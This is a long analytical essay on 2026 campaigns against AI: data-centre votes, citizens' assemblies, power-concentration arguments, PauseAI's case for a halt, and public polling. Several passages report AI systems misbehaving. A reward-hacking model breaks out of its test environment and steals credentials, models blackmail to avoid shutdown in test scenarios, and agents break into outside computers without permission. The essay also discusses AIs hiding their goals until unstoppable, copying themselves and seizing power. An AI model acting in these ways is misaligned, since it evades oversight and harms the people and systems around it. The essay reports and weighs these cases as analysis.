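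Organisers answer that the voters wanted a say as well as lower bills. More than half of the measures began as citizens' initiatives, according to Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026). The article traces the movement to Memphis, where Black-led groups challenged pollution from Elon Musk's xAI site and the lack of public oversight. These groups belong to a tradition of environmental activism concerned with who benefits from industry and who bears its burdens. Some politicians have also linked data centres to public control. Abdul El-Sayed, who was running for the US Senate in Michigan, published terms for data centres in January 2026. His campaign, Abdul for Senate, followed in June with *First, Do No Harm* (2026), a plan to bring AI itself under "human democratic control".

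A better argument for the organisers is that a data centre is almost the only part of the AI industry that needs a town's permission. People can vote on zoning but not on training runs. That explains why those who distrust AI companies would turn up at planning meetings, though it doesn't show how many of the people there are thinking about AI. The votes are strong evidence that people want control over what companies build near them, but weak evidence of what they want AI to be used for. Voters don't always demand a say, either. In Harwood, North Dakota, the industry's one victory, they rejected a rule that would have required public hearings on large industrial projects.

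Local vetoes can keep data centres out of particular towns, but they have had little effect nationally. In Pennsylvania a petition of some 1,800 signatures stopped a proposed data centre, according to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* reported that more than 300 local bans had delayed only three developments, totalling 2.3 gigawatts, while the industry expected to open 38 gigawatts by 2027. The National Law Review adds that scarcity may let the owners of existing sites charge higher rents. A company that loses a vote can also build elsewhere and train the same model there.

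### Consent, payment and a public share

Artists mostly ask for consent and payment. The Stealing Isn't Innovation campaign, which has about 800 signatories including members of R.E.M., objects to companies training AI on copyrighted work without either, according to International Business Times UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament*.

Consent alone would not give people a say in what AI is for. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 researchers, developers, activists and data workers, and orders what they wanted into three steps, each depending on the one before. People must first know what is happening, then be free to refuse, and only then can they have agency, meaning some power over the result. An illustrator who licenses her drawings for a fair fee has reached the second step, but she still has no influence over what the model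 is for, and she may still lose her next commission to it.

In 2023, Fight for the Future proposed barring large corporations from claiming copyright in AI-generated work. A publisher that could not copyright AI-generated pictures would have a reason to keep paying illustrators.

Other proposals would give the public a share of the proceeds from AI. One Project's *How to Make AI* suggests licences for companies that train on humanity's collective knowledge. In return, the companies would have to direct a significant share of their resources to public priorities, much as broadcasters once owed something for using the airwaves. It also proposes that governments commission AI for needs the market ignores. Neither idea requires the state to own a model. Switzerland has come closer to public ownership with Apertus, an open language model built by its public universities.

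### What citizens' assemblies have done so far

The demand for binding assemblies, which Pull the Plug has adopted, goes furthest, because the assemblies would make the decisions. Most assemblies so far have been advisory, including the Swiss one of November 2025. Its organisers at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and the University of Geneva wrote to 7,000 randomly chosen addresses. Of the 734 people who answered, 177 offered to take part for four days, and the organisers drew 40 of them by a weighted lottery that balanced age, sex, education and political views. Those chosen questioned experts and members of parliament, argued in small groups, and voted on the final wording.

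The members produced 20 proposals, including a federal AI office, an author's right to refuse the use of their work by AI, and a levy on providers whose AI permanently destroys jobs. They also wanted to limit how much AI may decide by itself, summed up as "AI, good servant, bad master". None of the proposals was a pause or a ban, and on average members left with a more favourable view of AI than they arrived with.

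That is a caution for campaigners who expect an assembly to side with them, though 40 people are a small sample. The organisers also had an interest in the outcome. EPFL's AI Center helped to pay for the event, EPFL professor Marcel Salathé introduced members to the subject, and one proposal asked for lasting research funds for institutions including EPFL. Members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11.

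Governments have been slower. An Irish parliamentary committee recommended a national assembly on AI in June 2026, according to Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Its vice chair, James Geoghegan, was still proposing one in November, according to The Irish Times' *Fine Gael considers ‘AI dividend tax credit’ for businesses* (2026). That month, about 150 randomly selected EU citizens gave the European Commission 23 recommendations on democracy, with AI as one topic among many. The Commission said the recommendations would inform its work, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. Pull the Plug did not yet exist when a British petition for an assembly with binding recommendations closed in September 2025. The petition received 85 signatures, according to Parallel Parliament's *Hold an urgent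 Citizens’ Assembly on AI and enact its recommendations*.

Anthropic and OpenAI have both sought public input, but each company decided what to ask and whether to act on the answers. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project drew up principles with about 1,000 Americans in 2023 and trained a model on them. The model turned out less biased in some areas. But when Anthropic wrote a new constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, it used a small internal team and a few outside experts. OpenAI paid ten teams to prototype ways of gathering public input, and Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks little came of it.

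Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, nevertheless wants the companies to collect people's views first, since only their chatbots can ask hundreds of millions of people the same question in a week. Slower assemblies would then correct the results. She concedes that the models have skewed values and that the companies have an interest in the outcome. The protesters who shouted "no!" outside Meta would probably not want Meta to collect their views.

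*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes a way to give an assembly real force without a new regulator. A council of 100 randomly chosen Americans would select three constitutions for AI models from texts that AI developers, researchers or petitioners with 100,000 signatures had submitted. A company would have to adopt one of the three to win federal contracts. The council could influence how a model behaves but not whether anyone builds it.

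### Two expert versions of the worry

Experts share much of this concern, which they call power concentration, where a few companies, states or people gain lasting control over others through AI. A United Nations panel of 40 specialists warned in its first report that concentrating AI's capacity and profits in a few countries and companies threatens democracy and could lead to authoritarian rule, according to Mail.ru's *Эксперты ООН видят угрозу в сосредоточении разработок ИИ в нескольких странах*. Avoiding concentrated power is also one of the five themes of the Pro-Human Declaration, which Steve Bannon signed along with the AI researchers Bengio and Stuart Russell. But the two most developed expert arguments describe a rather different problem from the one the marchers describe.

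Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that nobody can seize a country alone. A would-be dictator needs soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep things running, and coups often fail because too many of them refuse. AI that could do their work would remove that check. The paper describes three ways this could happen. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally. Somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that the army or government then adopts. Or a small group could keep the strongest models to itself and use them to plan, hack and persuade better than anyone who might resist. The proposed remedies include rules against AI that helps with coups, audits for hidden loyalties, and wider access to powerful capabilities.

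*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas, Ammann and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over society without anyone plotting it. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI becomes a cheaper substitute, that dependence weakens, and so does the pressure to treat people well. A state that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less to lose by ignoring its citizens. The effects also reinforce one another, because companies that grow richer can use their wealth to loosen laws that protect workers. Each step might look sensible to whoever takes it, but the loss of influence could still become permanent.

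The concerns of campaigners and experts come closest in the ProPublica strike. The staff had leverage for a day because the newsroom needed them. If a publisher could run an investigative newsroom without reporters, a walkout would do it little harm. Kulveit and colleagues expect workers to lose leverage in this way across the whole economy. A campaigner who complains about losing a job and an expert who fears losing democracy may be worried about different parts of the same process.

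Campaigners and experts disagree about why it is bad for a few companies to steer AI without consent. The illustrator believes a company has already wronged her, whatever happens to democracy later, and that compensation or a change in the law could put much of it right. The experts care most about a loss that nobody could reverse, and for them her lost income matters mainly as an early step towards it. Campaigners blame particular executives, while Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures that would act on a well-meaning executive too.

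Public ownership of AI companies would answer the complaint that private investors take the profits, but by Davidson and colleagues' argument it could make matters worse if it left one head of government in sole control of the strongest models. Citizens' assemblies would be a better safeguard because a leader would need more people's agreement to make a decision. But their members, chosen by lot, could approve one useful new system after another, with everyone's consent, and still produce the economy that Kulveit and colleagues fear, in which nobody needs the voters any more.

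## The fear that AI will escape human control

PauseAI and ControlAI fear that a company will soon build an AI system it can neither direct nor switch off. A citizens' assembly could not steer such a system, and it would hardly matter who owned the company or how people had voted. PauseAI's *The extinction risk of superintelligent AI* also argues that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would give its operator far too much power, so the group wants democratic control as well as proof of safety.

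### The case for stopping, step by step

The argument starts from companies' attempts to build AI that is more capable than people. ControlAI's *Extinction from AI* establishes this aim by quoting executives, including Altman, who described OpenAI as "a superintelligence research company". PauseAI's *Why an AI takeover could be very likely* adds that such a system would soon act in the world and not just answer questions, because programmers can easily turn a text model into an agent. Its example was AutoGPT, an open-source program from 2023. Companies now sell agents as products, so hardly anyone disputes this point. Whether companies will succeed in building superintelligence is less certain, and PauseAI says it might take decades or arrive next month.

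Campaigners also claim that nobody understands such systems well enough to direct them. Engineers write the learning program, but the resulting model is a huge collection of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. PauseAI's *AI models are unpredictable digital brains* calls such models "grown, not programmed" and points out that researchers discovered, 18 months after GPT-4's training had finished, that it could hack websites by itself. AI companies largely admit this. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reported that they cannot always explain or predict how their systems behave, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that it was getting harder to tell how capable the best models are.

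People can often control things without understanding how they work. They rode horses for thousands of years without understanding their brains, and most people who ask a chatbot to tidy up a letter get what they asked for. The campaigners' argument therefore also requires that today's methods of directing AI will stop working. The main method has been to have people rate a model's answers, then train it to give answers that rate well. Raters cannot judge work they cannot follow, so this method should work less well as models become more capable than their raters. PauseAI quotes OpenAI's concession that it "could scale poorly to superhuman models".

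The third claim is that people could not stop a superintelligent system whose aims differed from theirs. PauseAI argues that switching it off might fail, because a system clever enough to know about the switch might behave well until it was sure nobody could use it. It could also copy itself onto other computers, earn money, and hire or threaten people to do what it could not. PauseAI supports this claim by comparing the speed of neurons with that of computer chips. The comparison is poor, since a model needs an enormous number of chip operations to produce a single word. Copying is a much better reason to worry, because a company can run thousands of copies of a good model at once, which it cannot do with a good engineer.

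PauseAI then argues that because a takeover need happen only once, its likelihood "approaches certainty" as companies keep building such systems. That is too strong, because it treats each new system as carrying the same risk, whereas people may learn something between one system and the next. A failed attempt by a weaker system would also give a warning, unless the first attempt came from a system already strong enough to succeed.

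Campaigners with this fear conclude that development must stop until somebody shows it is safe. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked for a pause of at least six months, and said that the more damage a system could do, the more confident its developers should be that it is safe. PauseAI (2024) set no time limit and proposed forbidding the training of any general model more powerful than GPT-4 unless its safety could be guaranteed. It set the limit at 10^12 parameters (the numbers that make up a model), 10^25 calculations in training, or abilities likely to exceed GPT-4's. An international agency would approve large training runs and releases. Companies surpassed GPT-4 long ago, so the same limits today would stop nearly all work on new general models. If alignment turns out to be unsolvable, PauseAI would never let the work resume.

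ControlAI wants the narrower ban on superintelligence. It does not support moratoriums on data centres, which marchers in Denver asked for, because such moratoriums do not address the risk of extinction.

### One marcher's version

Chris, a 33-year-old who gave only his first name, spoke to a reporter at PauseAI's London march in November 2026. Yeni Şafak quoted him at enough length to compare his argument with the experts'. He acknowledged twice that his fears sounded like science fiction, and he hedged nearly every prediction with "potentially" or "could". His wording was more careful than that on some of PauseAI's own pages.

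Chris worried that AI could do "really crazy things" if it did not share human values, and that it would do "whatever it thinks it's been programmed to do". Researchers call this misalignment, and it can come about in two ways. Designers cannot write down everything they want, so they train a system on a stand-in, such as a score, and the system may find a way to satisfy the stand-in that nobody wanted. OpenAI showed this in 2016 with a boat-racing game, in which a program rewarded for points instead of for finishing learned to go round in circles hitting the same targets. Training can also produce an aim that matches the intended one only in the situations covered by training. For example, an assistant rewarded by reviewers for honest answers might learn to be honest, or it might learn only to avoid falsehoods that reviewers would catch. Both would score equally well, but they could give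 different answers to questions that the reviewers could not check.

Chris merges the two, although his word "thinks" hints at the second. His word "programmed" is misleading, because the difficulty is that nobody programs these aims in. He also asks for more than control requires, since a system with no human values would still be under control if it reliably obeyed and accepted correction.

There is recent evidence that flawed scoring can lead to much worse behavior than a boat going in circles. In August 2026 Anthropic published an experiment on a model trained in a setting where it could cheat its scoring system. In later simulated tests, the model broke out of its enclosure, stole credentials and attacked infrastructure while trying to finish its task, according to Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is as worried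 about the future as any of the marchers but considers the risk from current models low.

Chris's most alarming line was that AI could "extinguish human life in its quest to attain further power". The expert version of this fear is called instrumental convergence. Whatever a system's final aim, it will usually do better if it has more resources and nobody switches it off or changes its aim. PauseAI gives the example of an AI that someone has asked to calculate pi. More computers would produce more digits, and a machine that is off produces none, so the system would pursue power in order to calculate more digits. Chris mentions both the power and the programmed task but doesn't say that one serves the other, which is his most important omission. Without that explanation, someone could fairly object that machines have no ambition.

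The evidence that real systems behave this way is mixed. ControlAI's *What is AI Extinction Risk?* claims that AIs trying to escape a shutdown have lied, resorted to blackmail and even tried to kill people "in testing scenarios". In such tests, researchers typically invent a situation in which a model has a goal, a reason to expect its replacement and an opportunity to do harm. If the model then blackmails an imaginary executive, the test shows that it can do so, but not how often it would do so outside such a setup. The model may just be continuing a familiar story. PauseAI itself says that language models can mimic a ruthless dictator as readily as a helpful mentor. Even if the model were only playing a part, though, blackmail could still harm a real executive.

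AI has also misbehaved outside simulations. In July 2026, AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into outside computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The same month, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models got onto the internet during tests and into real computers without permission, according to Eastern Eye's *Why are companies unable to do anything*. Anthropic had deliberately switched off its usual cybersecurity safeguards for those tests, and misconfigured test environments contributed. The incidents are therefore evidence of careless testing as well as of AI overstepping its task, but they do not show a system trying to keep power.

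Finally, Chris said experts were warning that AI could "soar straight past" human level to superintelligence, potentially within a year or two. He did not say why it would go so fast, but the reason experts give is recursive self-improvement. Once AI can do AI research, each generation helps to build a better one, so progress speeds up. Both Hubinger and Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, call this their main worry, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81*. Chris's timetable is at the short end of theirs, since Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and Hubinger of the next ten years.

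Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Pachocki has said that OpenAI's internal results made him more confident of something similar. Outsiders cannot easily check either claim. One reason to expect slower progress is that an experiment that occupies thousands of chips for a month still takes a month, however quickly an AI wrote the code for it.

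The speed matters to the rest of the argument. One commenter on *The Problem*, an essay arguing that AI could cause human extinction, complained that it relied on very fast progress. The commenter thought it would be much harder to say whether a takeover was likely if people had three years to work with nearly human-level systems before anything stronger arrived. Chris's version depends on speed even more, because he gives no other reason why people could not stop the AI, saying only that it would be powerful "beyond our wildest dreams".

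He is right to treat all this as separate from cybersecurity, which he called a massive concern of its own. He demanded an immediate moratorium on training larger systems until people can do it safely, in almost the same words as PauseAI.

Two other marchers gave shorter versions. Josh, 24, said an AI smarter than all humans could be a risk to all of them, but didn't explain how greater ability would lead to danger. Alastair, 60, said of the race between companies, "Nobody will win this race." ControlAI makes the same point more fully, arguing that if nobody can control a superintelligence, the first company or country to build one hands control to the AI.

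### Paperclips and bombs

The best-known illustration of a harmless aim with terrible results comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in 2003 imagined a superintelligence told to make paperclips. It turns the Earth, people included, into paperclips and factories to make them. The example shows that the danger requires no malice. PauseAI tells the same story about a pi calculator, and makes a similar point by noting that people destroy animals' habitats without hating the animals.

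The paperclip story also misleads in two ways. It suggests a stupid machine that takes instructions too literally, while experts worry about one that understands what people meant and does something else. And nobody gives a modern model a single aim. Training draws on vast amounts of human writing and leaves a mixture of habits, some of them contradictory. Amodei argued in January 2026 that the case for inevitable power-seeking rests on a hidden assumption that an AI must be fixated on one narrow goal. A commenter on *On the Adolescence of Technology*, which discusses his essay, replied that people had carefully argued for this conclusion rather than assumed it. By September Amodei was describing the agents in the July break-in as a "fanatically devoted collective". He was not endorsing the paperclip story or claiming that the agents had a lasting goal of their own. But agents can evidently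 be single-minded about a task for long enough to do damage, whatever mixture of habits they started from.

The nuclear comparison is even more common. The 2023 extinction statement mentions nuclear war, and PauseAI models its proposed agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The Indian Express' *‘Gambling with our lives’* quotes a social media user who responded to Coxon's resignation with "We are building the bomb again only this time, it thinks". The comparison fits the politics fairly well, because each side races out of fear of the other. Both technologies also depend on something scarce that inspectors can look for, enriched uranium for bombs and advanced chips for AI. The chips come from a highly centralised supply chain.

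Nuclear deterrence works, so far as it does, because governments control their weapons and can threaten to use them. By the campaigners' own account, no government could control a superintelligence, so having one would bring no advantage. If leaders believed that, they would have less reason to race than they had with the bomb. But the comparison with the bomb may persuade them that a superintelligence is worth racing for, because countries that got the bomb did gain power from it.

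Superintelligence also differs from nuclear weapons in that it has not been demonstrated, whereas atomic bombs were known to work after 1945. Controls on AI would also be harder to enforce, because uranium enrichment has stayed difficult while the cost of training a model of a given ability keeps falling. PauseAI expects that someone will one day be able to train a dangerous model for a few thousand dollars, perhaps on a home computer. It therefore suggests considering limits on publishing better training methods and on improving computer hardware. The IAEA, which inspects nuclear sites but does not license them, has no comparable powers.

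### Taking insiders at their word

Chris relied on "a lot of people who are experts" and did not claim to have worked any of this out himself. The groups rely on experts too. ControlAI's explainer has more about who believes in the danger than about why they believe in it. Most citizens could not check an argument about alignment, just as most patients cannot check a diagnosis.

Campaigners most readily cite the 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, a single sentence that makes reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio. It gives no date or probability and does not demand a pause, and several signatories went on building more capable models. Campaigners add their own conclusion to the warning. That is legitimate, because an engineer who says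 a bridge may collapse does not get to decide whether the town closes it. But campaigners should be open about which part is theirs and about when the statements they quote were made. PauseAI and ControlAI both quote Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, which he wrote in 2015, before OpenAI existed.

When Coxon resigned in September 2026, the resignation post said that those who develop AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before the decade is out. Others had resigned with similar warnings, including William Saunders of OpenAI and Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic, but Coxon's post reached over 170 million views, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Coxon thought it spread because people had seen the summer's cyberattacks. PauseAI's head, Maxime Fournes, told supporters it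 was "the kind of chance we have dreamed of".

Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic, backed Coxon. "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" he wrote, and his own estimate of the chance was above 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one, according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. On 12 September Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman and Elon Musk said they agreed. President Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a hoax.

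Sceptics suspect that companies talk about extinction to make their products seem all-powerful, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) noted. Anthropic told investors that advanced AI could pose "existential risks to humanity", and in November it still raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. The sale could be taken as support for the sceptics, but the warning is little evidence of what executives believe, because lawyers put every conceivable danger into such documents to avoid lawsuits.

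The suspicion fits Coxon badly. He gained fame, but he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before he would have received any shares, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. It fits Amodei better, since he wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That does not make him insincere, but commercial interest may have influenced which kind of slowdown he found attractive, and his plan lets Anthropic keep training models.

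What a witness could see matters at least as much as his motives. Hubinger's answer on whether Anthropic has a plan for aligning superintelligence deserves a lot of weight, because he sees this every day and his answer embarrassed his employer. His estimate of the chance of extinction deserves much less, because neither he nor anyone else has observed a superintelligence. Coxon worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model first learns from large amounts of data, so he could report how fast models were improving and what colleagues said in private. He also said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, and that he was worried about what the pressure to race would lead to. This admission makes him more believable, but it weakens his charge that neither company was acting responsibly.

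Counting the experts on each side does not help much. Hinton and Bengio shared computing's Turing Award with Yann LeCun, who has long dismissed fears of extinction. Many who do worry have read the same essays and worked at the same few companies, and people who find the danger plausible are more likely to look for jobs in AI safety. So a thousand signatures represent far fewer than a thousand independent opinions. A change of mind is more informative. Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who had long expected progress to be gradual and manageable, said in September that he saw "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term, according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). He also announced that he was joining OpenAI's non-profit safety team, a move PauseAI would not have advised.

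Insiders disagree even more about what to do. Amodei thinks the pause that campaigners demanded in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of the time were too weak to learn from. In his view, trying to solve alignment on them would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Campaigners who cite his alarm in 2026 ought to answer his argument about 2023. They could point out that he has been inconsistent about what is possible. In January 2026 he called the idea of stopping or even substantially slowing the technology "fundamentally untenable", and eight months later he proposed slowing it.

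It seems reasonable, then, for citizens to trust insiders' accounts of what they have seen themselves, especially when the insiders lose something by speaking out. Insiders' forecasts are good evidence that the people closest to the technology have not ruled out disaster, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is and no evidence that a halt is the right response.

### If change comes slowly

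Some experts accept that AI is transformative but do not expect it to escape control in this way. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. A hospital with an excellent model, for example, still has to change its procedures, train its staff and settle who is liable. The researchers expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its very good performance on tasks whose results are easy to verify and its weaker performance on open-ended ones. They take seriously the prospect that AI will automate AI research, but do not assume that superintelligence would follow.

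Much research is open-ended, which gives them a reason to doubt the feedback loop that Chris's timetable depends on. Their point about slow organisations is less reassuring about loss of control, because it applies to AI that somebody has to adopt, and an agent can break into a computer without the owner adopting it. Their better answer to that danger is resilience, meaning a society's ability to absorb attacks and failures, which they call the most neglected defence against AI risks. They also want institutions to reform, so a campaigner could support much of their programme without giving up the demand for a pause.

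PauseAI replies that nobody knows, and that this uncertainty is a reason to stop. On its takeover page, it argues that people should act as if superintelligence will come soon "because the consequences of being wrong are so severe". In a flyer, it acknowledges the uncertainty and calls it "stunningly reckless" to ignore the experts' warning. It also asks whether anyone would board a test flight if the engineers thought the plane had a 14% chance of crashing. Aircraft engineers would base such a figure on tests and past crashes, which AI researchers do not have. But even if the engineers were only guessing, passengers would be right not to board, provided they had somewhere safe to wait.

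The argument for delay depends on how much harm waiting would do. If AI only saved people time, a delay of a few years would be worth accepting to avoid even a slight chance of extinction. But Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. For people in his father's position, the harm from delay is as irreversible as anything PauseAI fears, although it falls on some people and not on everyone who will ever live. Campaigners can reasonably discount promises from a man who sells AI, but then they should discount his warnings somewhat too.

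Caution also needs a limit, or it would forbid anything for which somebody could imagine a catastrophe. In its introduction to an interview with David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the campaign group Evitable, Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* argued that those who want to give the state great new powers must show that disaster is plausible "rather than merely imaginable". The events of 2026 go some way towards meeting that test, because they make it plausible that capable agents will do serious harm nobody ordered. But the claim that no one could stop them is still an inference from what a much stronger system might do.

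A pause could also backfire, according to the AI researcher Nora Belrose, because chips would keep improving during it and developers could leap ahead all at once when it ended. PauseAI's *Mitigating pause failures* describes this as a serious but unlikely concern and proposes pausing the relevant hardware improvements as well. Others object that researchers need to build stronger models to learn how to make them safe. PauseAI would let its proposed agency approve certain training runs for that purpose, so the pause would be less absolute than the placards suggest.

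The hardest question for PauseAI is what would show that AI is safe. If a dangerous system would behave well until nobody could stop it, good behaviour in tests proves little, and PauseAI agrees that tests alone are not enough. Researchers would need to be able to look inside a model and identify its goals. They can do that research on existing models, which a pause would leave running and which Amodei calls "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He hopes for an extra year or two to work on them, while PauseAI would wait as long as the work takes and accepts that it may never succeed.

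## Do the campaigns speak for the wider public?

Polls suggest that most Americans and Britons share the campaigners' unease and several of their demands. Far fewer would wait as long as safety research takes, as PauseAI would. The exact share depends heavily on the question's wording and the other answers offered. Much of the evidence comes from half a dozen American polls in September 2026, when insiders' warnings of extinction were getting heavy news coverage.

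### Fear of people and fear of machines

The highest figure for fear of extinction that month was 73%, in Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September. The pollsters asked how concerned people were that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival, and 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. This is a low bar, because people can be somewhat concerned about a threat without expecting it to happen.

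The pollsters also asked which concerned people more, humans using AI to harm humanity or autonomous AI agents harming it. Humans were the greater concern for 52% and AI agents for 33%, while 12% gave no opinion and 2% volunteered that AI would do no harm. In a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults on 16–18 September, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to harm others.

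On this evidence the public is closer to the campaigners against deepfakes and autonomous weapons than to PauseAI. But people have not dismissed loss of control. If 73% are concerned about human survival and 52% worry more about human users than about AI agents, at least a quarter of Americans must hold both views (73 + 52 − 100 = 25). The third who worry more about the agents are also a large group, given that Chris, the London marcher, twice admitted this fear sounded like science fiction.

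Quinnipiac's question did not offer misdirection as an answer. Someone who mainly objects to a few rich people making all the decisions had to choose between malicious humans and rogue agents, or give no opinion. British evidence suggests that a third option would have been popular. *What the UK public thinks about AI* reports that in a December 2025 survey with an effective sample of 2,774 adults, 68% expected AI to benefit mainly "the wealthiest households and corporations" and only 10% the working or middle class. A focus group member called Mira replied, "Not us. Just the billionaires," when the researchers asked her who would benefit.

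### How 63% makes a headline

The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico on 13–15 September. According to Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. These groups total 63%, or 37% without those who saw a moderate risk.

Depending on their sympathies, an editor could therefore write either that 63% of Americans see at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity or that 63% do not see a significant risk. Both would be correct, because both figures include the 26% who see a moderate risk.

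Politico counted respondents who chose the middle of the scale among the worried. It reported that 63% of Americans "say AI could destroy humanity one day". Common Dreams quoted this summary but changed "say" to "fear" in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) used a stronger word, though a person who picks the middle of a scale is probably not terrified. Other outlets got the numbers wrong. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds of respondents warned of "moderate risk", and Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor* put the moderate group at a third.

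The labels are also vague. One person might call Hubinger's estimate of above 10% a moderate risk, and another an emergency.

Public First also put the question to more than 2,000 people in each of Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain. Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* reports that across these countries and the United States, between 55% and 65% chose one of the three more worried answers, and an average of 12% chose "almost certain". In France the figures were 62.3% and 12.2%, according to Clubic's *Une majorité de Français voit un risque réel de destruction de l'humanité*. So Americans are about as likely as the French to see at least a moderate risk, but somewhat more likely to choose "almost certain".

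### Where the public agrees most

Support for rules on AI is much less sensitive to wording. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were opposed. A year earlier, in a Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, including 79% of Republicans. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. In the British survey from December 2025, 85% wanted stronger laws and 10% would rely on voluntary guidelines.

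Human control is just as popular. *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (Fortune, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 adults by the AP-NORC Center at the University of Chicago on 24–28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. That demand appears on PauseAI's placards, but almost anyone could agree with it, including the heads of the AI companies.

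Distrust of the companies comes closer to being distinctive to the campaigners, but most people share it too. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans who should determine how advanced AI develops, and the companies came fourth, behind international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientists. People are more willing to believe the companies' employees. About half of Americans in Politico's poll thought the industry's warnings of extinction were sincere, while 26% saw them as marketing.

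Many people also distrust the governments that campaigners want to take charge. *What the UK public thinks about AI* reports that 80% of Britons distrust their government's ability to control AI. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reports that 39% of Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party to handle AI well, a larger share than trusted either one. Pull the Plug could cite these figures in favour of citizens' assemblies. They are more awkward for PauseAI, because the pause it wants needs governments that can enforce it.

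### Slower, but how much slower?

Polls suggest that most Americans and Britons think AI is developing too fast. AP-NORC found that 64% of Americans thought so, while 8% thought it was developing too slowly. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on 20 September, in which 55% called a slowdown a good thing and 13% a bad thing. Greenberg's *70% of UK Public Concerned About the Economic Impact of AI* quotes Elena Simperl of King's College London, who concluded from a May 2026 survey that the British public "isn't asking us to slow down on AI". That is hard to reconcile with the 65% of Britons who had said five months earlier that AI was developing too fast.

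A halt is more divisive, and support for one varies widely with the question asked. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025) is based on a sample of 1,509 American adults. The Future of Life Institute also surveyed the subject, but it campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence, so its result needs more caution than the others. In a poll for the radio station LBC in late September 2026, the polling firm Opinium asked people in Britain about a pause. LBC published the results in *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*.

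| Survey | What people could choose | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Verasight, US, July–August 2025 | Favour or oppose a temporary pause on AI that outperforms humans at most tasks, until stronger rules exist | 67% |
| Future of Life Institute, US, 2025 | An immediate pause until developers prove AI safe | Just under two-thirds |
| Politico's poll in Blaze Media, US, September 2026 | Pause, because AI is already good enough, or continue, because more advanced AI could bring large benefits | 48% (31% would continue) |
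| Opinium's poll for LBC, UK, September 2026 | Pause the most powerful AI until there are stronger safeguards, stop it altogether, or other answers | 37% pause, 18% stop altogether |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, US, September 2026 | Stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, slow down, or two other answers | 30% (47% would slow down) |

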